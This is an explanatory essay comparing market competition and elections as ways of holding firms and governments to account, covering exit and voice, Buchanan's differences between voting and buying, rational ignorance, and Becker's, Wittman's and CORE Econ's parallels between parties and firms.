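# Market competition and elections compared as ways of holding corporations and governments to account

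## What it means for a firm or a government to be held to account

Market competition and elections are two of the main ways ordinary people put pressure on large organisations. Customers whom a company treats badly can take their money to a rival, whereas a government can go on taxing citizens it treats badly, though in a democracy they can vote its leaders out. Economists and political theorists disagree about whether competition makes companies serve customers more reliably than elections make governments serve voters. Much of the disagreement depends on what they choose to compare.

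In a hypothetical example, one person's phone company drops her calls and overcharges her, while another person lives in a city where the buses run late and rubbish piles up on the pavement.

| Action | What it costs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The customer switches network | An hour or two, perhaps a fee for ending the contract early | She has a different service within days, and the old company loses one monthly bill |
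| The customer complains | Time on hold | Perhaps a refund for her, and perhaps nothing for anyone else |
| The resident complains to the city | A call or an email | Perhaps a rubbish truck |
| The resident votes against the mayor | A short trip, after a wait of up to several years | He gets a new mayor only if enough others vote the same way, and he owes his taxes in the meantime |
| The resident campaigns | Many evenings | An uncertain result, which his neighbours enjoy whether or not they helped |
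| The resident moves away | A house sale, perhaps a new job and new schools | He has a different city government at once, and the old one loses a household until somebody else moves in |

Leaving is easy and effective for a customer, but it is the hardest of a resident's options, and voting, which is easier, works only if many other people vote the same way. Residents of real cities may have even less power than this suggests. *I Would, but I Need the Eggs*, an essay on corruption in big cities, argues that residents tend to stay put under bad government and that big cities rarely have real competition between parties, so poorly informed voters can punish only the worst conduct.

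### What counts as accountability

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) defines one person, A, as accountable to another, B, if there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf and B has the power to punish or reward A for how A does it. In this sense, chief executives are accountable to their boards, boards to their stockholders, and elected politicians to their electorates. Fearon's examples do not include customers, presumably because a business such as a phone company sells things to its customers but was not appointed to act for them.

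Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, hold that a sanction amounts to accountability only if the person imposing it has a right to judge the other by some standard, and both sides recognise the standard and the right. Much ordinary pressure does not meet this test. Nineteenth-century states that bargained over tariffs limited what the other side could get, but Grant and Keohane do not count either as accountable to the other, because neither had taken on any prior obligation. A customer who walks out of a shop seems closer to a party in a tariff negotiation than to a voter. A post on an LSE blog about choice in public services similarly argues that a provider may respond to demand, as a supermarket does, without being accountable, because the citizen has no general right to insist that a private provider offer what she needs.

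Other theorists are more willing to count markets as a form of accountability. In *Democratic Accountability*, Goodin treats accountability as a relation in which somebody answers to somebody for some state of affairs, and allows these three elements to vary from one part of society to another. In this account, the state answers for its actions, through hierarchy, while firms answer for results, through competition. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* requires only two conditions, information and the ability to impose a sanction, and includes the market in its list of eight mechanisms.

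An organisation is accountable, in the sense most useful here, if the people it affects can detect poor conduct and penalise it. A stricter definition would also require an obligation to serve, but firms would fail it however they behaved, which seems the wrong way to settle a question about behaviour. The looser definition does leave out the right to an explanation, which a voter can demand of a mayor in public but most customers cannot demand of a company.

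Grant and Keohane also distinguish the view that the powerful should answer to the people their decisions affect from the view that they should answer to the people who entrusted them with power. In a city these are roughly the same people. In a phone company they differ, since the decisions affect customers but the power comes from shareholders. The company may therefore be highly accountable to its shareholders, as its chief executive might claim, and still be unaccountable to its customers.

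### Exit, voice and the three ways a voter can "leave"

Dissatisfied people's responses to an organisation are usually called exit and voice. Exit means leaving, either by buying elsewhere or by moving out of a jurisdiction. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, by complaint, protest, campaigning and, on most accounts, voting. The 1970 book that introduced both terms treated exit as generally free, unless loyalty held people back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that reconsiders the book, concedes that exit can be expensive for plain commercial reasons. A manufacturer that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a specialised part has to do the same with the next supplier. Such costs are smallest in ordinary consumer purchases, like the phone customer's. Hirschman was more interested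 in how exit and voice help a failing organisation to recover, and there voice has the advantage of conveying more detail than a silent departure.

Both terms also apply to public services. In *Accountability in Public Services*, Paul (1991) says accountability depends on whether the public can turn to another supplier and whether people can influence the service by taking part or protesting, with or without another supplier.

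People use "exit" loosely of voters, however, and the looseness hides three quite different acts.

Of a citizen's options, voting for another party is probably the least like changing shops, although it looks the most like it. Some theorists class party-switching as exit because a governing party that loses a bloc of supporters has lost something it needs. But a customer who picks another supplier gets that supplier, while a voter who picks another party gets whichever party wins, as does everybody else. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, therefore list voting as a collective form of voice, alongside petitions, marches and pressure groups.

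Moving to another jurisdiction resembles changing shops, because a household can get the government it chooses without waiting for a majority. But it has to change its home, and perhaps its work and schools, to change its rubbish collection. In an online survey on local services, Dowding and John found only a weak relationship between dissatisfaction and moving away. According to earlier research, this is because households rarely move purely because of local services. The same research found that households that have already decided to move do compare the taxes and services of different local authorities in the area. So a badly run city might lose newcomers without driving out many residents, which puts some pressure on it, but less than a shop faces.

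Emigration is like a local move, but it is harder and requires another country willing to let the person in. Even so, a right to leave can matter a great deal to people whom nobody listens to. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that exit can give them power without demanding much of them, and that democratic theorists have been too quick to leave it to economic markets.

Dowding and John add a kind of exit that does not require moving house. Parents, for example, can take a child out of a state school and pay for a private one. They have left the service but not the government, which still taxes them.

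### Managers and firms, officeholders and states

Careless comparisons of corporations and governments most often go wrong by confusing the people in charge with the institution they run. A phone company's managers come and go, but the firm continues to own masts and sign contracts. Similarly, officeholders govern for a time, but the state, which taxes and makes law, continues after they leave.

An election removes officeholders, so its counterpart in business is the dismissal of managers. The counterpart of a firm's closure is the collapse of a state, which no ordinary election brings about. Comparing a firm's bankruptcy with a government's election defeat therefore compares the end of one organisation with a change of staff in another. Customers cannot sack a chief executive as voters can sack a president, but they can withdraw the money that keeps the whole firm going, so the company is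 not necessarily under less pressure.

Even when we compare leaders with leaders or organisations with organisations, voters and customers have different powers. Voters can dismiss officeholders directly. Customers can get managers removed only if enough of them leave to reduce revenue, and the board notices and blames the managers rather than outside conditions, and any of these steps can fail. Customers have more power over the organisation itself, because they can put a firm out of business by no longer buying from it, while taxpayers have no comparably easy way to stop paying.

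Firms and governments also overlap. Dowding and John point out that a local authority can invite companies to compete for its refuse contract without giving any household a choice of company. The companies compete for the council's custom, so a resident whose bin hasn't been emptied must rely on voice and complain to the council.

Even when compared at matching levels, firms and governments also differ in whom their rules bind. Grant and Keohane observe that officeholders make rules that bind the people who put them in office, whereas employees do not make rules for their employers. A phone company's terms bind only the customers who sign them.

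### How a sanction works

A sanction comes after the event, but it can improve conduct in two ways. It can deter bad conduct, because people who expect punishment behave better beforehand, and it can replace a bad performer with a better one. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, credit re-election with both effects but warn that officials who need votes may pander to public opinion and give too little weight to minorities.

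Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, modeled whether the threat of replacement is enough to hold politicians to account in the long run. In each period, a voter looks at the incumbent's past performance and either keeps that politician or draws a new one from a pool. The politician then works or shirks, which the voter can't see and can infer only imperfectly from a noisy result. Some politicians are good types who always work, and the rest are opportunists who value office and dislike effort.

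Deterrence acts on the opportunists. Reduced to a single step, an opportunist's calculation is to work when

κ < δ(q₁ − q₀)V

where κ is the cost of effort, V is the value of staying in office, δ is the weight the politician gives to the future, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances of keeping the job after working and after shirking. A phone company that is thinking of running down its network does a similar sum, with the savings in place of κ, the future profit from a customer in place of V, and the chance that the customer stays in place of the two q's. The company does it over many customers, so its losses grow with each one who goes. The mayor either keeps the job or does not.

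Kartik and colleagues found that conditions that help elections deter shirking can make them less reliable at replacing opportunists with good politicians. When effort is easy, performance is easy to judge and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which every incumbent works in every period. But the same conditions also allow equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking forever. In these, voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a good record because they expect an opportunist with a good record to shirk more than a newcomer would. When conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working all the time, every equilibrium eventually settles on a good politician, who stays and works.

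The model is a benchmark. It assumes one voter at a time who always looks at the record, and "eventually" could mean a long time. But it does show a difference between voters and customers. Voters in the model replace an incumbent with an unknown draw from the pool, while in comparable models of competing firms, as Kartik and colleagues note, a consumer who leaves can go to an established rival with its own track record. The phone customer can ask a neighbour what the other network is like, but the resident can ask only how the challenger did in some earlier, different job.

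### Measuring reliability

One form of accountability could be more reliable than another in any of three senses. It could be more likely to punish neglect, it could punish neglect before it can grow as large or last as long, or its punishment could protect a larger share of the people affected.

The speed, likelihood and size of a penalty, and the range of people it protects, can lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose that a tenth of a phone company's neglected customers leave each year, and that a neglectful mayor has an even chance of losing an election held every four years. The company will almost certainly start to lose revenue in the first year, but only a little. The mayor may face no penalty for four years and then may lose office. The two penalties also differ in whom they protect. If the company can treat customers in town differently from those in a valley that only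 one network reaches, departures in town do little to protect the valley customers. A new mayor takes over the whole city, including the streets where nobody voted.

The chance of being punished for neglect also means little unless we know the chance of being punished for doing well. A coin toss would remove half of all neglectful mayors but deter none of them, because it would remove half of the diligent ones too. In the formula above, q₁ and q₀ would be equal, so effort would not improve a mayor's chance of staying in office.

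Scholars take three positions on how markets and elections compare. The first is that markets discipline firms more tightly than elections discipline governments, because a customer's choice determines what that customer gets, while a single vote almost never changes the outcome. The second is that competition for votes works much like competition for customers, since parties that want office have to offer what voters want for much the same reason that firms have to offer what customers want. The third, which derives from Hirschman, is that complaint and participation matter as much as leaving, so anyone who counts only departures will misjudge both firms and governments.

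## The view that markets discipline firms more tightly than elections discipline governments

Economists in the free-market tradition have made most of the case for this view. The argument below combines points from several of them.

1. A buyer's choice takes effect, whereas one person's vote almost never does.
2. A buyer chooses item by item, while a voter has to take a whole package of policies.
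3. A buyer who chooses badly bears the cost, and so has a reason to choose carefully. A voter who chooses badly shares the cost with everybody else.
4. Buyers choose every day, and voters every few years.
5. A seller needs the buyer's consent for each payment, and a government does not need the taxpayer's.
6. Therefore neglect costs a firm its revenue sooner and more surely than it costs officeholders their jobs.

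The five premises fit a shopper buying bread almost perfectly, but they fit a patient choosing a surgeon or a tenant signing a lease much less well. They also mostly describe the person choosing, while the conclusion describes the organisation, so the argument still needs an account of how individual choices add up to pressure on a firm.

### The penny ballot and consumer sovereignty

Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, traces the first significant comparison of spending to voting to a 1905 textbook by the American economist Frank Fetter, who called the market a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote. In 1922 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used the idea to answer Sidney and Beatrice Webb, British socialists who argued that rich owners dominated their fellow citizens under capitalism. Mises said that owners hold only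 a mandate from consumers, who can revoke it at once. In 1934 Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, likened market bidding to a continuous election under proportional representation.

Mises gave the idea its best-known form in his 1949 treatise *Human Action*. Businessmen steer the ship, he wrote, but the consumer is the captain. A shop that misjudges its customers loses money, so it has to buy from whichever suppliers help it please them most cheaply. Those suppliers have to choose their own suppliers in the same way, so consumers end up directing manufacturers they never meet.

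Mises thought that buyers' choices count more fully in a market than voters' choices do in an election. Only votes for the winning side shape policy, whereas "on the market no vote is cast in vain." Publishers, for example, print poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make bread for people on special diets. He admitted one exception, monopoly prices. He also accepted that the rich have more votes in the market than the poor, but defended this inequality as the result of earlier market votes.

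William Hutt, an English economist who worked in Cape Town, coined the term "consumers' sovereignty", using it in a manuscript he circulated in 1931 and then in a 1936 book. Economists now usually use it to mean that buyers' choices determine what firms produce. Hutt's own definition was more political. He wrote that consumers are sovereign when they have not handed over to political institutions, for authoritarian use, the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. The term puzzled its first readers, including the *Economic Journal*'s reviewer, who admitted to not understanding it.

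Desmarais-Tremblay stresses that Hutt offered consumer sovereignty as an ideal for judging economic systems, not as a description of how firms behave. Hutt's concept is therefore not evidence that firms obey their customers. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, adds that Hutt gave only passing attention to efficiency and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. Hutt doubted the social value of persuasive advertising and criticised earlier liberals for assuming that competition would sustain itself. He wanted a strong state to protect it from cartels and trade unions. If he was right, market discipline depends partly on a government that protects competition, and that government must also be held to account.

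### Buchanan's six differences

In *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market*, the economist James Buchanan (1954) argued that the slogan "one dollar, one vote" is at best partly apt. It draws attention to the unequal power of rich and poor but hides five other differences between voting and the market. He compared an idealised competitive market with an idealised pure democracy, in which citizens vote on measures themselves. The comparison includes no officeholders, so it bears on accountability only through its claims about consumers and voters.

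A buyer chooses for herself and is certain of the immediate result, but a voter chooses for a group and could not be sure which measure would pass even if he could foresee what each would do. Voters may therefore have reason not to choose the option they like best. To isolate this effect, Buchanan assumed that people know equally much about both kinds of choice, though he suspected that buyers usually know more. He and Gordon Tullock later softened the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They observed that groups make a series of decisions, so members can reduce some of the uncertainty by trading support on one decision for support on the next.

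The buyer's certainty is also limited. The phone customer knows she will get the network she picks, but she doesn't know whether it will work in her kitchen.

Buyers treat prices as outside their control. Voters know that they are helping to decide for everyone, and Buchanan expected this to change what they want. A man may vote for the prohibition of alcohol and keep visiting his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. A trader who puts up a billboard may vote to ban billboards, either because he thinks the town would be nicer without them or because he would gain if his rivals also had to take theirs down. The bootlegger may serve his customer very well while that customer, as a citizen, wants him out of business. Even perfect market discipline would therefore make firms serve only the wants that people express by buying.

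When many people share responsibility for a decision, it will be made whether or not any one of them thinks about it, so each can abstain or choose carelessly. Buyers cannot leave the choice to others in this way. Buchanan and Tullock remark that a consumer who never goes to market will starve, unless he hires a professional shopper. Tullock draws the same contrast in a 1969 essay quoted by Cafe Hayek (2017), arguing that a man choosing a car puts the right amount of effort into finding the best one because he alone bears the loss if he chooses badly.

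Cars seem an awkward example, because brake failure harms other people too. Buchanan was more careful, claiming only that buyers weigh their own costs more precisely, and he warned that these may not be the right costs from society's point of view. Buyers also learn little from mistakes they cannot recognise, however strong their reasons to choose well. A patient may never learn whether an operation was necessary, and a householder may find out what an insurance policy excludes only after a flood.

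People can divide money into small amounts, and a shopper who wants more of one thing usually gives up only a little of another. A vote is indivisible, and the options on a ballot usually exclude one another. Buchanan imagined a market that worked like an election, in which everyone had to spend their whole income on a single good in each period, and concluded that most goods would disappear from sale. But he attributed most of the difference to the things people vote on. A town can't build two-thirds of a bridge, whatever method its residents use to decide, so elections look clumsy partly because people use them for choices that can't be divided.

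Elections involve coercion, since an outvoted citizen has to accept the result. In Buchanan's ideal market nobody is in a defeated minority, because each dollar both buys something and shifts production slightly towards it. But he acknowledged that if a product is worth making only on a large scale and too few people buy it, the firm withdraws it, and those who did buy it resemble outvoted citizens. Mises's poetry readers can get their books because a print run can be small, whereas residents of a remote valley who want a phone mast get nothing until there are enough of them to pay for one.

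Buchanan did not accept that this makes the two systems equal. Buyers disappointed by a product's withdrawal did at least get it while it was on sale, and voters cannot choose measures that nobody puts to a vote, just as buyers cannot choose goods that nobody sells.

People usually have unequal incomes to spend in markets but, at least ideally, equal votes in elections. Buchanan described the inequality in markets as one of power and denied that it was one of freedom, which he defined narrowly as the absence of coercion. A society could in principle vote to redistribute income first and then leave the remaining choices to the market.

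Buchanan expressly declined to compare markets and voting by how efficiently they achieve social goals. He thought markets have the advantage in individual freedom and in the rationality of individual choices, but that more rational individuals need not produce a more rational society. He thought voting may have the advantage in motive, since a sense of taking part in a common decision may bring out the best in people and make them think of the general interest. In his view, liberals had probably neglected this merit and socialists had exaggerated it. He also pointed out that people have to decide by voting which matters to leave to the market.

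### Packages and fixed election days

Bundling means that people have to accept a whole package to get the parts they want. A resident who likes the mayor's schools but hates the rubbish collection has one vote to cover both. The mayor can neglect the rubbish and keep that vote as long as the resident expects that switching would lose them more on schools than it would gain them on rubbish collection. More generally, an organisation can neglect one thing as long as the harm to people doesn't outweigh its advantage over rivals on everything else.

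Firms, like governments, can neglect people who would lose more by switching to a rival. A phone company with the best coverage can leave its callers on hold for an hour, because giving up the coverage would be worse for them than the wait. A rival with nearly the same coverage protects callers because they lose little by switching, which limits how badly the company can treat them. Voters in a city dominated by one party are therefore in a similar position to phone customers in a valley with only one network.

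Bryan Caplan, an American economist who is generally sceptical of democracy, argued on Econlib (2008) that neither bundling nor infrequent choice explains why elections work worse than markets. Houses and jobs, the most important things people choose in markets, are also large packages that they choose rarely. House-hunters make up for this by shopping around, and sellers by studying what buyers want. Getting out of a bad house is expensive, as is recalling a bad politician, but both happen. Caplan believes that the markets for houses and jobs still work much better than democracy, so he concludes that the main difference must be something else.

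Readers of the post made the good objection that a house-hunter can compare hundreds or thousands of packages, all of them houses, while an American ballot usually offers two, each covering everything from schools to foreign policy. Buyers can also pay more for a third bedroom or a shorter commute, and can repaint the walls afterwards without asking anyone. Another reader's objection seems closest to the truth, that the problem is more that voters have to choose together than that their choices are bundled. A disappointed owner can pay to move, but a disappointed voter cannot hold a recall election alone, even if just as willing to pay for it.

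Even when each customer chooses rarely, a seller can face customers' choices all the time. A household may buy a house once in twenty years, but some household buys one every day, and later buyers can see what happened to earlier ones. If phone contracts last two years and their start dates are spread evenly, about one customer in twenty-four becomes free to leave each month. A phone company that neglects its customers can therefore start losing money within weeks, as long as those customers notice and act, which many may not. Voters all choose on the same day, and between elections they can only threaten to vote the government out.

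### The weight of one vote

Anthony Downs, an American economist, drew the best-known conclusion from the weakness of a single vote. Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, an article of 1957, began from the rule that a fact is worth learning only if it improves a decision by more than it costs to learn. A better-informed voter may cast a better vote, but this does the voter no good unless that vote decides the election. Most citizens therefore do best to stay uninformed even if the election matters a great deal to them. Economists call this rational ignorance. The gain from studying before an election is roughly

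p × B × d

where p is the chance that the vote decides the result, B is what the voter gains if the better party wins, and d is how much studying raises the chance of picking that party.

Suppose, for example, that p is one in ten million, B is $10,000, and studying would turn a certain mistake into a certain success, so that d is 1. Studying is then worth a tenth of a cent, which justifies about a third of a second of reading for somebody who values time at $10 an hour. If the same person is comparing two insurance policies that differ in value by $200, p is 1 because nobody else has a say, and the comparison is worth up to $200, or twenty hours' work. The insurance choice involves one-fiftieth as much money as the election, but studying it carefully is worth up to 200,000 times more.

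Most American voters have less than a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts from the week before the 2008 election to estimate how likely each state was to be both tied and necessary for victory. A voter in the states where a vote counted most, such as New Mexico and Virginia, had about a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, while the average American had a one in sixty million chance. The odds change from one election to the next. Gelman (2016) put them at one in two million in Pennsylvania and one in three million in Florida, but so low in Wyoming and Oklahoma that voters there had almost no chance of affecting the outcome in the electoral college.

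Downs thought voters would pick up some free information from the radio and from conversations at work, and that some would learn more because they enjoy politics, expect a very close result, hope to persuade other people or want to lobby. But he worried that people would leave the learning to others, since a well-informed electorate benefits everyone whose interests the majority shares, including those who stay uninformed. Governments can compel people to pay taxes for defence, but they cannot easily compel them to become informed, because nobody agrees on how much a citizen ought to know. As a result, government serves the majority less well than it would if voters were informed, and people who care intensely about a single policy get more than their share of attention.

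Scholars disagree about whether voters reason like this. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in the lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, attributes most political ignorance to rational behaviour and points out that it has persisted despite better education and easier access to information. Jeffrey Friedman, editor of the journal *Critical Review*, replied in *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013) that most voters have never asked themselves whether their vote might be decisive. He notes that economists did not work this out until 1957, so it can hardly be obvious. If Friedman is right, voters may still be ignorant, but not for the reason Downs gave, and making each vote count for more might not lead anyone to learn more about politics.

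The small weight of one vote does not show that elections discipline governments less tightly than markets discipline firms, because one customer hardly matters to a large firm either. A phone company with ten million equal customers is certain to lose a ten-millionth of its revenue when one leaves, while one vote has a tiny chance of removing a government from office. Firms and governments come under pressure only when many people act. Customers, however, have a private reason to choose well, which voters mostly lack. A customer leaves to get better phone service, and punishes the company without having to care whether it suffers. A voter who takes the trouble to identify a bad mayor does so almost entirely for other people's benefit.

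Voters can decide an election together even when no single vote does. A reader of Gelman's blog recalls the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota, which Al Franken won by 312 votes out of nearly three million, so a few hundred voters could have reversed the result.

A large electorate can also make up for much individual ignorance. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, Martinelli (2003) distinguishes the claim that individual voters learn almost nothing from the stronger claim that elections therefore serve the majority no better than a coin toss. In his model, voters choose between two options without knowing which is better for them. Each can pay for a hint that is right with probability ½ + x, and a larger x costs more. As the electorate grows, the x that voters choose shrinks towards zero, just as Downs expected.

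The result of an election depends on how much effort it takes voters to give it even a little attention. If the effort rises with the cube of the amount of attention, the better option almost always wins in a very large electorate. If it rises with the square, the better option wins about 74 per cent of the time for one choice of stakes and very few committed partisans. If even the first bit of attention takes real effort, voters in a large electorate learn nothing and the better option wins only half the time.

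Even a tiny advantage per voter can make the majority reliable. If a million people vote and each has a 50.1 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. A misleading campaign that pushes everyone the same way can make the majority wrong however many people vote. Martinelli's model also implies that elections in which voters acquire information are nearly always very close, which real ones often aren't. The model therefore shows that ignorant voters don't necessarily make an election a coin toss, but it doesn't establish that actual elections reach the right answer.

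### Voters who care about other people

The rational ignorance calculation includes only the voter's personal gain. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) also include benefits to others. The chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people who gain from a better government rises in about the same proportion. For a voter who cares about those people, the expected value of a vote therefore stays roughly constant as the electorate grows.

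Suppose, again for illustration, that the better party would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. A one-in-ten-million chance of securing that total is worth $3,000. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of their own would value the chance at about $30, compared with a thousandth of a cent for their own share. That could justify spending an hour or two finding out which party is better.

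This depends on the race being open. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that gives a minimum for that probability. If the forecast of vote shares has a single peak, the probability is at least about 2q/n, where n is the number of voters and q is the probability that the weaker candidate wins. With ten million voters and an underdog who has a one-in-ten chance, the minimum is one in fifty million. When the underdog has almost no chance, the minimum is close to zero. Gelman tells one reader that a tie in California is far less likely than one in twenty million. The economist John Quiggin, who defends the same account of voting on Crooked Timber, acknowledges that it doesn't settle why people vote when one side is bound to win.

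Concern for others also makes the voter's task harder. A selfish voter needs to know only which party is better for their own household, while a public-spirited voter has to judge what is good for millions of strangers. Buchanan argued that when people vote for a project that does not benefit them, an observer can hardly tell whether they are putting the public interest first or have failed to think about what the project costs.

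### Payment by consent

The remaining premise is that people must fund governments but can choose whether to fund firms. In *Private Governance, Public Governance and Sexual Harassment*, the American economist Russ Roberts says that he has to pay his taxes or go to jail, but he doesn't have to shop at Amazon. Mises made the same point about the "chocolate king", who loses his kingdom as soon as people prefer to spend their pennies elsewhere. The difference is real, but compulsory taxation protects the state rather than any particular officeholder.

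Roberts also thinks that small groups can put pressure on firms by refusing to pay, a power they lack over politicians. In 2017 the broadcaster NBC dismissed the presenter Matt Lauer almost immediately after allegations of sexual misconduct. Franken and Representative John Conyers also faced allegations but were still in Congress when Roberts wrote. NBC could lose money if only a minority of viewers cared enough to switch off, whereas a candidate can disgust a minority and still win.

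The comparison is less clear-cut than it seems. Roberts acknowledges that NBC was probably also worried about lawsuits, so its response cannot be credited entirely to its customers. Both politicians announced their departures that December under pressure from colleagues, without waiting for an election. Roberts also acknowledges that neither system had protected the women concerned in the first place.

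Roberts admits that people who want less government, himself included, tend to overstate how strongly firms compete and understate how responsive governments are to citizens, and that their opponents do the opposite. He still thinks the contest between political parties is closer to a cartel than to a competitive market. Economists who compare parties with firms reject this judgement.

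## The view that competition for votes works much like competition for customers

The American economist Gary Becker set out the basic idea in *Competition and Democracy*, a short article of 1958. He defined an ideal democracy as one in which people seek office "through perfectly free competition for the votes of a broadly based electorate". *Accountability and Political Competition* (Camargo and Degan, 2019) quotes this definition before examining whether such competition helps voters. The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter had already written that individuals in a democracy gain power "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote" (quoted in *The Marketplace of Democracy*). By adding "perfectly free", Becker brought in the economist's standard of perfect competition. In his ideal democracy, a party that takes more from voters than good government costs loses office to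 one that offers the same government for less, just as a firm in a perfectly competitive market loses its customers to a rival if it charges more than its costs.

Becker did not think real democracies met this standard. He suggested they might fall so far short that it would be better to put up with a private monopoly than to have the government regulate it. The parallel between parties and firms therefore doesn't automatically favour government. Either kind of competition can fail, and the disagreement is about how badly each fails in practice.

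### Wittman's challenge

Donald Wittman, another American economist, took a much more favourable view of real democracies in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989). He reasoned that if a different policy would leave voters better off overall, some politician could win votes by offering it, so voters should not miss out on large gains for long.

Critics usually reply that politicians look after themselves, that voters know too little to stop them and that legislators struggle to agree on anything. Wittman answered that rivals for office limit opportunism because they gain by exposing it. Party reputations also spare voters from studying each candidate, much as a hotel chain's name spares travellers from inspecting the rooms. A party that values its name has a reason to restrain members who would damage it, just as the chain has a reason to drop a hotel with dirty sheets. Majority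 rule prevents a single legislator from holding up a deal that nearly everybody wants, and committees and party leaders make deals easier to arrange.

Wittman then argued that models of government failure assume that voters are extremely foolish, that competition is seriously lacking or that bargaining is far too expensive. His fellow economists are suspicious when critics of markets assume such things about customers and firms, and he thought they should be just as suspicious in politics. A phone customer can't inspect her network's engineering any better than a resident can audit the city's accounts, so anyone who believes that brand names and reviews tell customers enough has to explain why party labels and newspapers don't do the same for voters.

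James Buchanan, who had earlier listed the differences between voting and the market, accepted part of this. With Geoffrey Brennan, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, he argued that economists should use the same model of human behaviour in both settings, and that anyone who uses two must justify doing so. Otherwise, they argued, nobody could isolate the effect of changing the institution. But the same person can behave differently under different rules. Someone who shops carefully might vote carelessly because, as Downs pointed out, one vote carries little weight. Wittman's challenge rules out assuming that voters are stupider than customers, but it doesn't remove this difference in their incentives.

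His best answer is that voters can manage with very little information. That is plausible for broad questions such as whether taxes should be higher, on which a party's name conveys a good deal. It is less plausible for rubbish collection. A hotel chain's reputation depends on its rooms, whereas a party's reputation in a city may depend mostly on what its national leaders do, so a bad mayor can shelter behind a popular label. Wittman developed the argument in a later book, *The Myth of Democratic Failure*, and Boudreaux (1996) called his review of it *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?*

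### The same sum for a firm and a government

The free online textbook *The Economy* puts the parallel into algebra. In CORE Econ's *The parallels between political and economic competition*, a firm chooses its price to maximise

(P − C)Q

where P is the price, C is the cost of producing one unit and Q is the number of units it sells. A self-interested government chooses its tax to maximise

(T − C)D

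where T is the tax it collects each year, C is the annual cost of public services and D is the number of years it can expect to stay in office. What officeholders extract above the cost of services is political rent, the counterpart of a firm's excess profit. CORE Econ's *Modelling a self-interested political elite* includes in C whatever the officeholders could have earned as ordinary civilians, so the rent is purely a reward for holding power.

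A firm that raises its price sells less, and the demand curve shows how much less. A government that raises taxes without improving services can expect to lose office sooner, a relationship CORE Econ calls the duration curve. Even a government that takes no rent will lose office eventually, because of a recession or war it could not prevent. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a year, the government can expect to last ten years at most.

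Suppose the cost per unit, C, is 2 and the firm's demand curve is P = 12 − Q. Its profit is then (10 − Q)Q, which is highest when Q is 5. The firm charges 7, sells 5 units and earns 25. Now suppose a rival starts selling something similar. Customers leave more readily when the price goes up, so the curve flattens to P = 4 − 0.2Q. Profit becomes (2 − 0.2Q)Q, which is again highest when Q is 5, but the firm now charges only 3 and earns 5.

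Exactly the same numbers describe a government, with taxes in place of prices and years in office in place of sales.

| | Steeper curve (less competition) | Flatter curve (more competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Price, or yearly tax | 7 | 3 |
| Units sold, or expected years in office | 5 | 5 |
| Profit, or total political rent | 25 | 5 |
| Markup as a share of the price or tax | 5/7 | 1/3 |
| Elasticity | 1.4 | 3 |

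Elasticity is the percentage by which sales, or time in office, fall when the price or tax rises by one per cent. In both cases the markup equals one divided by the elasticity:

(P − C)/P = 1/elasticity

On the steeper demand curve, a firm that raises its price by one per cent loses 1.4 per cent of its sales, and it can keep five-sevenths of the price as markup. On the flatter curve, it loses 3 per cent and can keep only a third. Similarly, competition for votes works by making a government more likely to lose office when voters respond to a tax increase.

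The government facing more competition lasts just as long as the one facing less. CORE Econ's *Scope for political rent-seeking under different political systems* attributes this to two opposing effects. With a flatter curve, the government gives up less tax to gain an extra year in office, so it has more reason to aim for a longer stay. But the flatter curve also shortens its expected stay at any tax above cost. When the curves are straight lines that start from the same maximum of ten years, the two effects cancel exactly. With other shapes, competition could lengthen or shorten a government's time in office. The number of years that leaders stay in power is therefore a poor guide to how well elections discipline them, since a mayor who lasts five years may be taking either 5 or 1 a year from the residents.

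In the extreme case the curve is flat. A firm that charges anything above cost then sells nothing, and a government that taxes above cost loses office at once. CORE Econ calls this an "ideal" democracy and says it would not attract purely self-interested politicians, so people with other motives would compete for office instead. But in the model of Kartik and colleagues, opportunists work only if their jobs are worth keeping, and losing a job that pays no more than the alternative is not much of a threat. Similarly, a firm that sells at cost loses little when a customer finds the product shoddy and doesn't come back.

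### What the formula leaves out

C is fixed in this model, so a government can overcharge for its services but can't let them deteriorate. The resident's uncollected rubbish fits the model only if we treat it as a kind of overcharging. The model also leaves out rulers who act from benevolence or ideology, or to favour their own families and regions, although CORE Econ lists all of these as common motives. Voters in the model care only about the tax. If they wanted different things from government, a party would have to decide whose wishes to follow as well as how much to take.

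D and Q also behave differently. A firm that charges 7 can see roughly how many customers it has lost. A government that taxes 7 keeps all its power until it is removed, and the five years it can expect to stay are an average. If its chance of removal is 20 per cent every year, it has an expected stay of five years but about one chance in nine of lasting ten years or more. Residents would have to pay 7 for that whole time, whereas people who won't pay the firm's 7 can go without its product.

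The model also doesn't cover what happens after the government falls. If its successor is just as selfish and faces the same duration curve, it will set the same tax, and voters will have replaced the government without lowering their taxes. A customer, by contrast, leaves an expensive firm because she has found something she prefers.

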